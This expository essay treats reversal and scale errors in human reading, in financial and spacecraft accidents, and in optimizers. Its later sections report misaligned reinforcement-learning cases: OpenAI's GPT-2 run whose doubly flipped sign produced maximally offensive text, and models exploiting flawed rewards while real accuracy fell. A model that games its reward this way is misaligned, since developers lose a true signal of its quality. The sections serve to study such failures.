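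The comparative illusion is another case. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people at first, but "more people" has to be compared with another number of people, and "than I have" does not supply one. Readers may come away thinking that other people have been to Russia too, or that others have gone more often than the speaker. The sentence is not strictly a reversal, because it has no clear literal meaning to act on, but it shows that readers can feel they have understood a text without noticing that they supplied part of its meaning.

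Expertise may help with some illusions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. According to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, people detect such errors more easily in subjects they are expert in. The illusion in depth-charge sentences is harder to overcome. In a German study by Paape and colleagues, people with better working memory slowed down at the difficult words but were no less likely to misread the sentence.

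### Whether the reader knows that she has repaired something

Readers can tell the writer about a correction only if they know they have made one. Roger Levy, a linguist who works on noisy-channel models, told MIT News in *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* that our comprehension is always correcting errors and that "most of the time we don't even notice it". This is an expert's judgement, and the experiments on odd sentences did not measure whether participants noticed their corrections. They recorded participants' answers, and a "yes" to the question about the daughter doesn't show whether the participant noticed the missing "to".

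The competing explanations of these answers lead to different predictions. Noisy-channel inference assumes that the reader takes in the words as written and compares them with alternatives, so the reader has the information needed to notice a repair. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* describes Levy's version of the model, in which a change of mind about earlier words produces an error signal that grows with the size of the change. A reader might respond by going back to check.

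Recordings of brain activity offer some support. Gibson reports an experiment in which 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". A late electrical response called the P600 appeared at "antidote", which is close to the sensible word "anecdote". It did not appear when the sentence ended with "hearse", which is just as wrong but has no obvious correction. Gibson and his colleagues therefore think the P600 reflects the correction itself, though it does not show that readers are aware of making one.

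The formula also doesn't explain how readers find the alternatives among the endless sentences a writer might have meant. Clark, Vigly and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, simulate a reader with limited resources who has to do this in real time. They use a computer model of ordinary language for the prior and a separate error model for the slips. Such a reader could miss a repair because the right alternative never came to mind.

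The "good enough" account starts from the same limits. It holds that people often take shortcuts, such as assuming that the sentence describes a normal event, instead of following the grammar to the end, which is slower. A reader who reads about a mother, a candle and a daughter already knows what probably happened. If this account is right, she may never have formed the literal reading, so she can't notice that it differs from her interpretation. This fits how easily people accept the sentence about head injuries. It explains less well why readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" are so sensitive to the number and kind of changes needed to repair it, or why errors in neighbouring sentences should affect them.

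A more sceptical view is that readers understand the sentence literally and go wrong afterwards, while answering the question. Bader and Meng, who have argued for this in earlier work, point to passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man". People often make mistakes when they have to name who did the biting, but rarely when they answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence. If they had misunderstood the sentence, they should often make mistakes in both tasks. On this view, the reader knew, at least briefly, what the text said, and some of the apparent repairs are mistakes in recalling it. She might then carry out a reversed instruction exactly as written, because nobody asks her a question before she acts.

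That explanation works less well for Bader and Meng's own experiments with German sentences. The sentence stayed on the screen with the question, and participants could take as long as they liked, so they had little to remember. Bader and Meng conclude that rational inference plays a part in how people read these sentences, but they do not rule out the other mechanisms. They also cite Paape, who argues that people use both careful inference and quick shortcuts, and that the balance depends on the type of sentence.

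A manager might tell her staff to report every correction they make to a written instruction. This could work for readers who consciously compare the text with an alternative. It would do little for readers who take a shortcut, because they would sincerely report that the instruction was fine. Asking these readers to say exactly what each line tells them to do would probably work better, because it makes them read the grammar. Even then, the man at the glue factory could recite his formula perfectly and have no reason to suspect that the 2 and the 3 were swapped.

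## Wrong entries carried out by machines without a reader

A literal executor checks an entry only against the limits its programmers built in, such as a rule that rejects any dose above 500 milligrams. This limit is a very crude prior, because it rules out 501 but does not distinguish between 5 and 499. Without a limit, the machine acts on any entry that fits the field.

In each of the four accidents below, a literal executor acted on a wrong entry.

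### An order with its two numbers swapped

On 8 December 2005, an employee of the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a recruitment company on its first day of trading, for 610,000 yen. The employee made a reversal error, swapping the two numbers and entering an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen each.

The Japan Times reports that the employee carried on despite an on-screen warning that the order was abnormal. The president of Mizuho Securities later said that someone had "unintentionally ignored the alerts" (domain-b, 2005). The exchange's computer accepted the order at 9:27 a.m., even though, according to CBS News, it was for about 41 times as many shares as J-Com had.

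The Tokyo Stock Exchange's software adjusted the order's price but not its quantity. The exchange later explained that the first price of a new share sets a lower limit for the day, and that its software treats any cheaper order as an order at that limit. J-Com's first price was 672,000 yen and its limit was 572,000, so the software offered the remaining shares at 572,000 yen instead of 1. Nothing limited the quantity, so buyers kept buying shares that did not exist.

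Exchange staff phoned Mizuho to ask whether the order was correct. Mizuho realized its mistake at 9:29, two minutes after the order, according to the news report *Mizuho Says Typing Error Sparked $3.5 Billion in J-Com Trades*. It tried several times to cancel, but was blocked by a fault in the exchange's software that appeared when the price rule had changed an order and buyers were still matching it. The automatic price correction had therefore helped prevent people from stopping the sale. The exchange first blamed Mizuho for not quoting the corrected price in its cancellation, but later apologized for doing so.

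Mizuho put its loss at about 27 billion yen ($224 million). According to Wright's *Japan*, it later sued the exchange, arguing that the losses should have been reversible.

### Won paid out as shares and as bitcoin

On 6 April 2018, the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities meant to pay 2,018 employees a dividend of 1,000 won for each company share they held. Someone at the firm typed "shares" instead of "won" (The Korea Times, 2018). The system credited 1,000 new shares for every share held, or 2,812,950,000 in all. That was tens of times more than the company's articles allowed it to issue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*. A colleague who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong, because 1,000 was correct.

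At least 16 employees sold some of these shares over 37 minutes, according to Aju Business Daily, and the share price fell by about 12% that day. The sellers had to wait three trading days to withdraw the money, so they never received it. But the firm spent about 9.5 billion won compensating investors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines*. A court later found that the firm had no internal monitoring of its employee dividend system, according to The Korea Times (2021).

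Almost eight years later, on 6 February 2026, an employee of the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made much the same mistake. Bithumb meant to give 620,000 won (about $420) to 249 users in a promotion. The employee entered the amount in bitcoin instead of won, and 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won, appeared in the users' accounts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026).

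Bithumb held only about 43,000 bitcoin, nearly all of it on behalf of customers. It could credit coins that did not exist because a customer's balance is an entry in the exchange's own database, and coins move only when someone withdraws them, according to The Korea Herald's *Beyond a ‘fat finger’*. Users sold about 1,788 bitcoin, and the price fell by as much as 17%. Staff realized what had happened at 7:20 p.m. and took about 15 more minutes to halt trading and withdrawals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin that day and eventually paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

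Two South Korean regulators inspected Bithumb six times between 2022 and 2025 without finding the weakness, according to CryptoPotato's *Bithumb Bitcoin Blunder*. Bithumb's chief executive also acknowledged that two smaller errors had preceded the accident. The company recovered the money both times but evidently still did not block impossible payouts.

Its larger rival Upbit says it has had such a block since 2017. Upbit's system blocks the distribution of coins that the exchange does not hold, and it pays promotional rewards from coins set aside beforehand. It would presumably have stopped the same typing mistake at once.

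*하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026) reports that South Korea's financial regulator plans to make every exchange automatically compare its books with its actual holdings every five minutes. Inspections after the accident found that three exchanges did so once a day. Comparing every five minutes would reveal a mistake much sooner, but unlike Upbit's block, the check could come after customers have started selling.

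### A wrong unit that looked plausible

The Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite launched in December 1998, fired small thrusters during its flight to Mars, and a program on the ground calculated the push from each firing. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the project's interface document required the result in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the program's output file as 1. The navigation software read this as 1 newton-second and underestimated the push by a factor of 4.45.

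This was a wrong line of code that ran after many firings, not a single typing mistake. Each run added a small error to the calculated path, and the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. An upper limit on the values would probably not have helped, because figures 4.45 times too small do not look impossible.

File errors kept the navigators from using the data for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could see signs that it understated the effect of the thruster firings, but they discussed the conflict by e-mail and did not use the project's formal procedure for reporting problems. The cause was also hard to find because radio tracking measures a spacecraft's speed only along the line from Earth, and these thrusters pushed mostly across that line. The spacecraft's own software calculated the pushes in the right unit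 and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch.

On 15 September the team made a course correction that should have brought the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the next week the estimated distance fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The team thought the orbiter could survive as close as 80 kilometres. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre, but nobody had prepared one, and the commands already running on board left no time for it.

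NASA lost contact with the orbiter on 23 September. Later calculations put its lowest altitude at 57 kilometres. Engineers found the wrong unit on 29 September, six days after the loss of the $125 million spacecraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. In a safety bulletin, NASA (2009) blamed testing that never confirmed that the software met its requirements.

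### Pharmacists and tenfold doses

In hospitals, a trained reader sees many wrong entries before they can affect the patient. Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, studied 252 tenfold errors that staff at a children's hospital had reported over five years, and 22 of the reports described harm to a patient. Clinical pharmacists in a US research network reported drug errors of every kind and stopped nearly half of them before the drugs reached patients. A nurse or a patient may have caught some of the others.

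These figures cover only the errors that staff reported, so they are a rough guide to how often pharmacists catch errors. Errors that nobody noticed are missing, which inflates the interception rate. But a pharmacist who fixes a decimal point with a quick phone call may not report it either, which lowers the rate.

Some errors also happen after the pharmacist's check. Doherty and McDonnell identified giving the drug as a particularly risky step, and drug pumps played a part in many of the errors. If a nurse sets a pump to ten times the right rate, the pharmacist's earlier check of the prescription can't catch the mistake.

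Children's doses are harder to check than adults' because they vary so much. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* gives the example of paracetamol. The standard adult dose is 1 gram, so a pharmacist would immediately question 10 grams. A child's dose depends on weight, and an amount far too high for a baby may be normal for a teenager.

Tse and Tuthill's *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* covers errors in children under 16 in which the dose was at least ten times too large or too small. According to Patient Safety Solutions, it reports 50 such errors, of which 43 were overdoses. Almost a quarter caused moderate or severe harm.

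Software that flags unusual doses can help, but only if someone has entered the child's weight correctly. The computer systems in Doherty and McDonnell's hospital let many tenfold errors through.

### Judges and a deadline written backwards

Courts sometimes have to decide whether to correct a drafting error in a law. The US Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets a party ask an appeals court to review a decision about whether a case belongs in state or federal court. The party must apply "not less than 7 days" after the decision. Taken literally, the party must wait a week and then has no deadline. Congress almost certainly meant "not more than".

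In *Morgan v. Gay*, Judge Smith (2006) read "less" as "more" in a law that set the time for applying to appeal. According to a Senate report on the law, parties had to file within seven days. The law gave the appeals court only 60 days to decide, which would make little sense if parties had no deadline to apply. A literal reading would also let the losing side delay its appeal for months or years as a tactic. The correction did not affect whether the application in this case was on time, because the defendants had filed on the seventh day, which satisfies both readings.

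In *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc*, Judge Easterbrook (2008) accepted an application that was in time under the law as written but would have been late under the corrected version. Vertrue's lawyers had posted it on the seventh day, and it arrived after that. Easterbrook did not dispute that the wording was probably a slip, but he held that people "always should be safe in relying on a statute's actual language". He also thought the literal reading did less damage than other judges feared, since a general rule would limit applications to 30 days anyway.

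Judges publish their reasons, so when they correct for an error in a statute, the correction is on record. But by the time of Easterbrook's decision, five other appeals courts had pointed out the error, and Congress still had not corrected the text.

English courts also correct drafting errors. In *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v First Choice Distributors* (2000), the House of Lords, then the highest court, read words into an Act because the drafter had clearly left something out. For contracts, it required that both the mistake and the correction be clear, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Chartbrook v Persimmon*. Proportion errors usually have several possible corrections, so requiring a clear one would rule out many repairs.

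### Knowledge, the power to stop and time

To prevent the harm, someone or something has to recognize the error, be able to stop the action, and stop it in time. Each accident lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Accident | Size of the error | Reported cost | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-Com | 610,000 times too many shares, at 1/610,000 of the price | 27 billion yen ($224 million) | Power: people knew within two minutes but could not cancel |
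| Samsung Securities | About 40,000 times too much, by value | 9.5 billion won (about $9 million) in compensation | Time: employees could sell before the firm intervened |
| Bithumb | About 98 million times too much, by value | 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation | Time: users could sell before the exchange intervened |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 4.45 times too small | A $125 million spacecraft | Knowledge: people saw a discrepancy for months but did not find its cause |

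Bithumb's error was the largest but cost the least, because most of the nonexistent coins never left its own database and it could take them back. Mizuho had sold to outsiders and had to buy shares back from them, and nobody could retrieve the orbiter. The orbiter's error, the smallest, lasted longest, probably because a factor of 4.45 is easy to mistake for an ordinary modelling problem.

A pharmacist knows the normal doses, can hold back the drug, and can often phone the doctor while the patient waits. Even so, the pharmacists in the US network prevented fewer than half of the errors they reported. Smith and Easterbrook had plenty of time and the power to correct the law, but they disagreed about whether a judge should do so.

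The first half of the thesis is therefore too strong, because an error can do harm even when a capable person sees it or its effects. The second half also needs qualifying, because a machine can reject or change an absurd value without understanding what the writer wanted, as with Tokyo's price rule and Upbit's block. But such limits stop only the values they cover. If someone at Upbit typed a reward ten times too large and the coins set aside were enough to pay it, the block would let the payment through.

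## What an optimizer does with a wrong sign or weight

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's computer received one bad order and carried it out. An optimizer given a bad objective instead searches for whatever scores highest under that objective as written, and a more thorough search finds it more reliably. Unless its designers have built it to treat the objective as possibly wrong, it has no other standard for judging results.

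At the clinic, 10 urgent and 20 routine patients want 10 free slots. The true harm of turning people away is 5U + R, where U and R are the numbers of urgent and routine patients turned away. If the receptionist chose patients at random, she would turn away on average 6.7 urgent and 13.3 routine patients, for a harm of about 47. A program that minimizes the reversed formula, U + 5R, turns away all 10 urgent patients and 10 routine ones, for a true harm of 60, which is worse than choosing at random.

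### The clinic example, solved

Suppose first that the program has to fill every slot. It then turns away exactly 20 people, so R = 20 − U, and U can be anything from 0 to 10. With this substitution, the intended formula becomes:

5U + (20 − U) = 20 + 4U

This is smallest when U is 0, so every urgent patient gets a slot, all 20 routine patients wait, and the true cost is 20. The same substitution turns the reversed formula into 100 − 4U, which gets smaller as the clinic turns away more urgent patients, so the program turns away all ten.

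| What the manager writes | The same formula in terms of U | Urgent turned away | Routine turned away | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize 5U + R (intended) | 20 + 4U | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Minimize U + 5R | 100 − 4U | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Minimize 0.5U + R | 20 − 0.5U | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Minimize 50U + R | 20 + 49U | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Maximize 5U + R, slots may stay empty | does not apply | 10 | 20 | 70 |

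Told to "maximize", a program that had to fill every slot would reach a cost of 60. If it could leave slots empty, it would turn everybody away and reach 70, the worst possible result. The manager could easily have forgotten to forbid empty slots, because she wouldn't need that rule if she had correctly written "minimize". An empty slot only raises the cost, so a program that minimizes the cost would never leave one.

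The two tenfold errors have very different effects. If w is the weight on urgent patients, a full schedule scores 20 + (w − 1)U, so the optimizer's choice depends only on whether w is above or below 1. The manager could write 2, 5 or 50 and get the same schedule. Writing 0.9 instead of 5 makes the result 40 points worse, the same loss as writing 0.

The threshold depends on the clinic, though. Suppose an urgent visit now takes as long as six routine ones. Seeing one urgent patient then means turning away six routine patients, so the threshold rises from 1 to 6. With the correct weight of 5, the program fills the day with ten routine patients, at a true cost of 60. With the 50 that the receptionist left on file, it sees one urgent patient and four routine ones, at a true cost of 61. The wrong weight now changes the schedule, but it adds only 1 to the true cost because the correct weight is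 close to the new threshold.

### Which changes to a reward leave the best policy alone

Multiplying a whole reward or cost by a positive number does not change which policy is best. If one schedule costs less than another under 5U + R, it also costs less under 50U + 10R. Multiplying by −1 reverses every comparison, so the worst policy becomes the best. Changing a single weight reverses some comparisons and leaves others as they were.

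In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analysed mathematically how the best policy responds to small changes in a reward. In Xu's model, an agent acts over many steps and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. If the stated reward is off by at most ε at each step, the value of the best available action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step changes that value by at most 0.1. But when two actions nearly tie, even a tiny error can make the best policy jump from one to the other, as it does at the clinic when w passes 1.

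Such a jump may do little harm. If the manager really thought it 1.01 times as bad to turn away an urgent patient but wrote 0.99, the program would swap ten patients for ten others, but the total harm by her true weights would rise only from 20 to 20.1. Tiny errors near a tie seem to do serious damage mainly when the reward also leaves out something the writer cares about. Xu's example is a language model rewarded only for its final answer. A sound argument and a shortcut with an invented justification then score the same, and a small change to the reward can switch the model from one to the other.

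Xu also proves that adding a bonus for random behaviour, known as entropy regularization, removes the jumps. Behaviour then shifts gradually as the reward changes, but the agent sometimes takes worse actions even when the reward is right.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the original model

Developers who train language models on a reward often use a related device, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalized reward as:

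R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward for that answer. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The model that earns the highest penalized reward is:

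π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. As with the noisy-channel formula, we multiply the two terms for each candidate and divide by the sum of these products over all candidates.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives them equally often. The better answer earns +1, the worse one earns −1, and β is 0.5. The exponential factors are exp(2), about 7.39, and exp(−2), about 0.14, so the better answer gets 7.39 / 7.52, or about 98%, of the probability.

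| Reward as written | Better answer | Worse answer | New probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | −1 | 98% |
| Sign flipped | −1 | +1 | 2% |
| Ten times too small | +0.1 | −0.1 | 60% |
| Ten times too large | +10 | −10 | almost 100% |

The rule about positive factors holds only when the factor applies to every term the optimizer adds up. In the third row, the reward is divided by ten but the penalty is not, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 5. The model therefore stays close to where it started.

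A reward that is ten times too large looks harmless in this table only because the example has just two answers and scores both correctly. A real reward also gives high scores to some strings nobody would want, and the penalty keeps the model away from them. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to produce positive text with no penalty, and it wrote phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly".

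Two of their practices would have limited the damage from a scale error. They adjusted the learned reward so that its scores for the original model's text averaged 0 and had a fixed spread, which cancels any constant factor present at that stage. In some runs they also let β vary until the model had moved a chosen distance from the original. If the reward were ten times too small, the model would move too little and the program would lower β. It could change β by at most 2% per update, so a tenfold correction would take at least 114 updates. At one update per batch, that is a small part of a run of about 1,950 batches.

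Some newer training methods also cancel such a factor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Rate or Fate?*, collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by their spread. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become 1, −1, −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 10.

None of these corrections helps against a wrong sign. A flipped reward has the same spread as the right one, and a model can move the chosen distance towards unhappy text as easily as towards happy text. The corrections don't fix a wrong weight inside the reward either, because they only rescale the total.

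### The flipped signs in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had a wrong sign in one of their training runs. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. Paid labellers chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward r. With the right signs, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

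A refactor, meant to reorganize the code without changing what it did, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their one-paragraph description doesn't include the code, but by "the reward" they presumably mean the whole of R, penalty included, because flipping r alone would have left the penalty working and the text fluent. On that reading, the bug reversed the penalty twice, so its sign ended up correct.

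| Signs | What the training maximizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − penalty | Happy, fluent text |
| Whole reward flipped | −r + penalty | Gibberish, because leaving ordinary English earns points |
| Whole reward flipped, and the penalty flipped again | −r − penalty | The lowest-rated text that is still fluent |

The formula for penalized training explains why the text stayed fluent. With r flipped, the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times exp(−r/β), and the old probability of gibberish is minute. If a string of nonsense starts out a billion times less likely than some fluent sentence and β is 0.5, the nonsense needs a flipped reward more than 10 points higher to become equally likely. A fluent but unpleasant sentence starts with a much higher probability, so it needs a much smaller advantage.

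The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them, even when the tone was positive. The reward model learned to give such text very low scores, and the flipped sign turned these into the highest scores available. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue, an outcome Ziegler and colleagues called "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

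Nobody had spotted the error in the code, and the researchers were asleep while the model trained, so they noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production, could have prevented it by letting any labeller halt the training. The suggestion makes sense only if labellers were seeing the output during the run, which would have put them in much the same position as the staff at Mizuho. The labellers' ratings may even have made things worse. In runs that collected ratings during training, the researchers kept retraining the reward model on them, so every honest low rating would have taught it more precisely which outputs to score low, and the flipped training would have pushed the language model towards those outputs.

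Popular versions of the story simplify the bug. Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* introduces a video about a researcher's typo and a single flipped minus sign. A single flip of the whole reward would probably have produced nonsense, which is bad for the experiment but harmless to readers. The model produced fluent text of the worst kind because of the second flip.

A forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, treats the case as the type of fault that, in a more powerful system, could lead to an outcome worse than human extinction. The case supports part of that argument because it shows that a sign error can leave a system's abilities intact while directing them toward the lowest-rated results. It doesn't show how often this would happen. The flipped run also lasted only one training job, and anyone who had looked at a few samples would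 have seen that something was wrong.

### Rewards that are wrong only some of the time

The OpenAI bug reversed every score. More often, a reward is right for most answers and wrong for some. For example, a program that checks a model's code by running a few tests will pass some faulty solutions and reject some correct ones.

Rad and colleagues asked whether such errors only slow the learning down or can reverse it. They summarize a checker by J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a perfect checker with its sign flipped has a J of −1. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, their simplified model of GRPO training has p change over time at the rate:

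dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. A checker that passes 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Bad answers die out, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the checker instead passes 20% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, J is −0.5 and the bad answers take over.

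To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming tasks and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, as the formula predicts. So even a very unreliable checker can be good enough if its errors are random and it does better than chance.

Real checkers, however, make errors that follow a pattern, and training can exploit a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with a checker that accepted wrong numbers close enough to the right answer. The models did worse when the accepted range lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer than when it lay on both sides, even though the one-sided range was half as wide. A one-sided range seems to push the model steadily towards guessing too high or too low. The harm a checker will do therefore can't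 be judged from the average error rate at the start of training.

### Reward errors that do no harm or even help

Some reward errors are not dangerous even under optimization, unlike the one in the flipped run at OpenAI. The clinic's 50U + R is a small example, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more general account. The paper sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial, according to their effect on the true reward during training.

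Their argument depends on the usual training method, policy gradient, which repeatedly raises the probability of answers that score above the model's current average and lowers the probability of the rest. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an answer is its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average. A good answer that the model rarely gives therefore gets only a weak push.

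In one of their examples, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. Suppose the model starts out giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and the others 69% (these percentages are invented). The average reward is −0.44. The push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. The second push is 26 times as strong, so training first moves almost all the probability to the mediocre answer. The average reward is then close to 0.8. The best answer now has only a small advantage over the average and a tiny probability, so progress nearly stops.

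Now suppose someone gives the mediocre answer −1 instead of 0.8, getting both the sign and the size wrong. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer gets a slight push downwards, and only the best answer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

On their account, two kinds of scoring error do little harm. If a bad answer gets a wrong score that is still below the model's initial average, training generally does not move the model towards that answer. If the model hardly ever gives an answer, a wrong score for it has little effect. This second protection weakens as training continues, because the answer must be exponentially rarer for the error to have little effect over a longer run.

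Errors in a reward do harm when they score a bad answer above the best one. They can also do harm when they give a middling score to a bad answer that the model often produces, because training may then stall at that answer. Shang and colleagues add that an error can slow training even when it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

They also tested the idea in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B to write texts that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a full point only if both were met. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with the half-point reward, but could learn both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

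The flipped run at OpenAI was still bad, since a reversed reward gives the worst answers the highest scores. The mathematical results are for a much simpler system than a language model, with a single prompt and exact calculations. It is also hard to predict which errors will be harmless. Shang and colleagues used their theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Their predictions were usually better than the standard ones, but the correlation with the actual results stayed below 0.4.

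### Faulty rewards in 2025 and 2026

Published accounts of simple sign or scale errors in a reward seem to be rare from 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that the errors are rare, because a team that finds a stray minus sign can remove it and repeat the run without writing about it.

The faults people do describe tend to be in how they built the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another project, Verma scored a model that searches for information using a reward with five components. The model exploited the combination, and Verma then made the reward depend on whether the answer was correct.

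*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a set of tests that caught three such exploits in a draft reward before training began. One was a fluent answer that contained no calculation. The researchers ran the tests before training because a bug in the reward ends up in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas a bug in the analysis of an experiment can be fixed afterwards.

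A wrong reward can also be hard to notice because the model may improve anyway. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with random rewards, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). J is zero for random rewards, so the formula of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic improvement. Models from two other families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

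Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a detail of the training method strengthens habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. A third explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo-2 responded differently to the same answers and random rewards, so at least part of the effect must come from the model being trained.

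*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared rewards across two model families and several kinds of task, and correct rewards still gave the largest gains in every comparison. But a developer who sees a score rise by 20 points may not know that the correct reward would have raised it by 30, and so have no reason to look for a bug. The low-resource language experiments therefore included a run with random rewards, and the researchers committed in advance to withdrawing any result that this run could match.

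## Why reviewers miss reversal and scale errors

When a score rises despite a bug, someone has to find the bug by reading the code. At OpenAI, nobody noticed the flipped sign until GPT-2 had finished training with it. Reviewers often miss errors because they hurry or trust the author, but the way people read may make reversal errors especially hard to see.

Suppose a programmer turns the clinic manager's priorities into this line and puts the weight on the wrong group:

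```
cost = urgent_refused + 5 * routine_refused  # urgent patients count five times as much
```

The reviewer learns from the comment and the names what the line is for, and then has to check whether the formula does it. If she also takes the formula's meaning from the comment, without working out which group the 5 multiplies, she is comparing the intention with itself and will always find a match.

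A reviewer who reads the intended meaning into a faulty line would be silently repairing it, as noisy-channel inference describes. The repair would be useless because the computer still runs the line as written.

The experiments on odd sentences support part of this explanation, especially those on the sentence about head injuries, which some people still misread after an explanation. But none of them used code, and reviewers expect mistakes. When participants knew a text might contain errors, they corrected nearly all the implausible sentences. The claim that code reviewers read a flipped sign as the correct one without noticing is therefore an inference, and it needs evidence from people who were checking a text for mistakes.

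### Moses and the ark

Asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark comes closer to a reviewer's task, because researchers usually warn participants that some questions are faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports four experiments with 914 people. In the first, 98 students answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The instructions said that some questions might be unanswerable, and every question offered "can't say" as one of four options. For 49% of the faulty questions, the students still chose the answer that would have been right with the correct name or term, such as "two" for the ark question. They also chose "can't say" for about 2 of the 20 sound questions, a mild over-correction.

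Ignorance explains very little of this. In the second experiment, 200 people recruited online also had to say afterwards which biblical figure took the animals on the ark, and answer a similar check for each of the other questions. Counting only the questions for which a participant knew the right name lowered the share of Moses answers from 54% to 52%.

Paying students for accuracy didn't help much either. In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They gave the Moses answer to 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions on average, compared with 8.9 for students paid a flat fee. They did not give more correct answers, because they mostly switched to "don't know". If reviewers are like these students, telling them the stakes are high may make them more hesitant without helping them find the error.

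Speckmann and Unkelbach think their results best fit partial matching, in which people compare only some of the words with what they remember and accept the question if enough of it fits. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* attributes the illusion to the "good enough" reading that may also explain some repairs of odd sentences. On either view, the reader never checks the name closely enough to correct "Moses" to "Noah". A reviewer would approve the text whether she mentally corrected the error or missed it.

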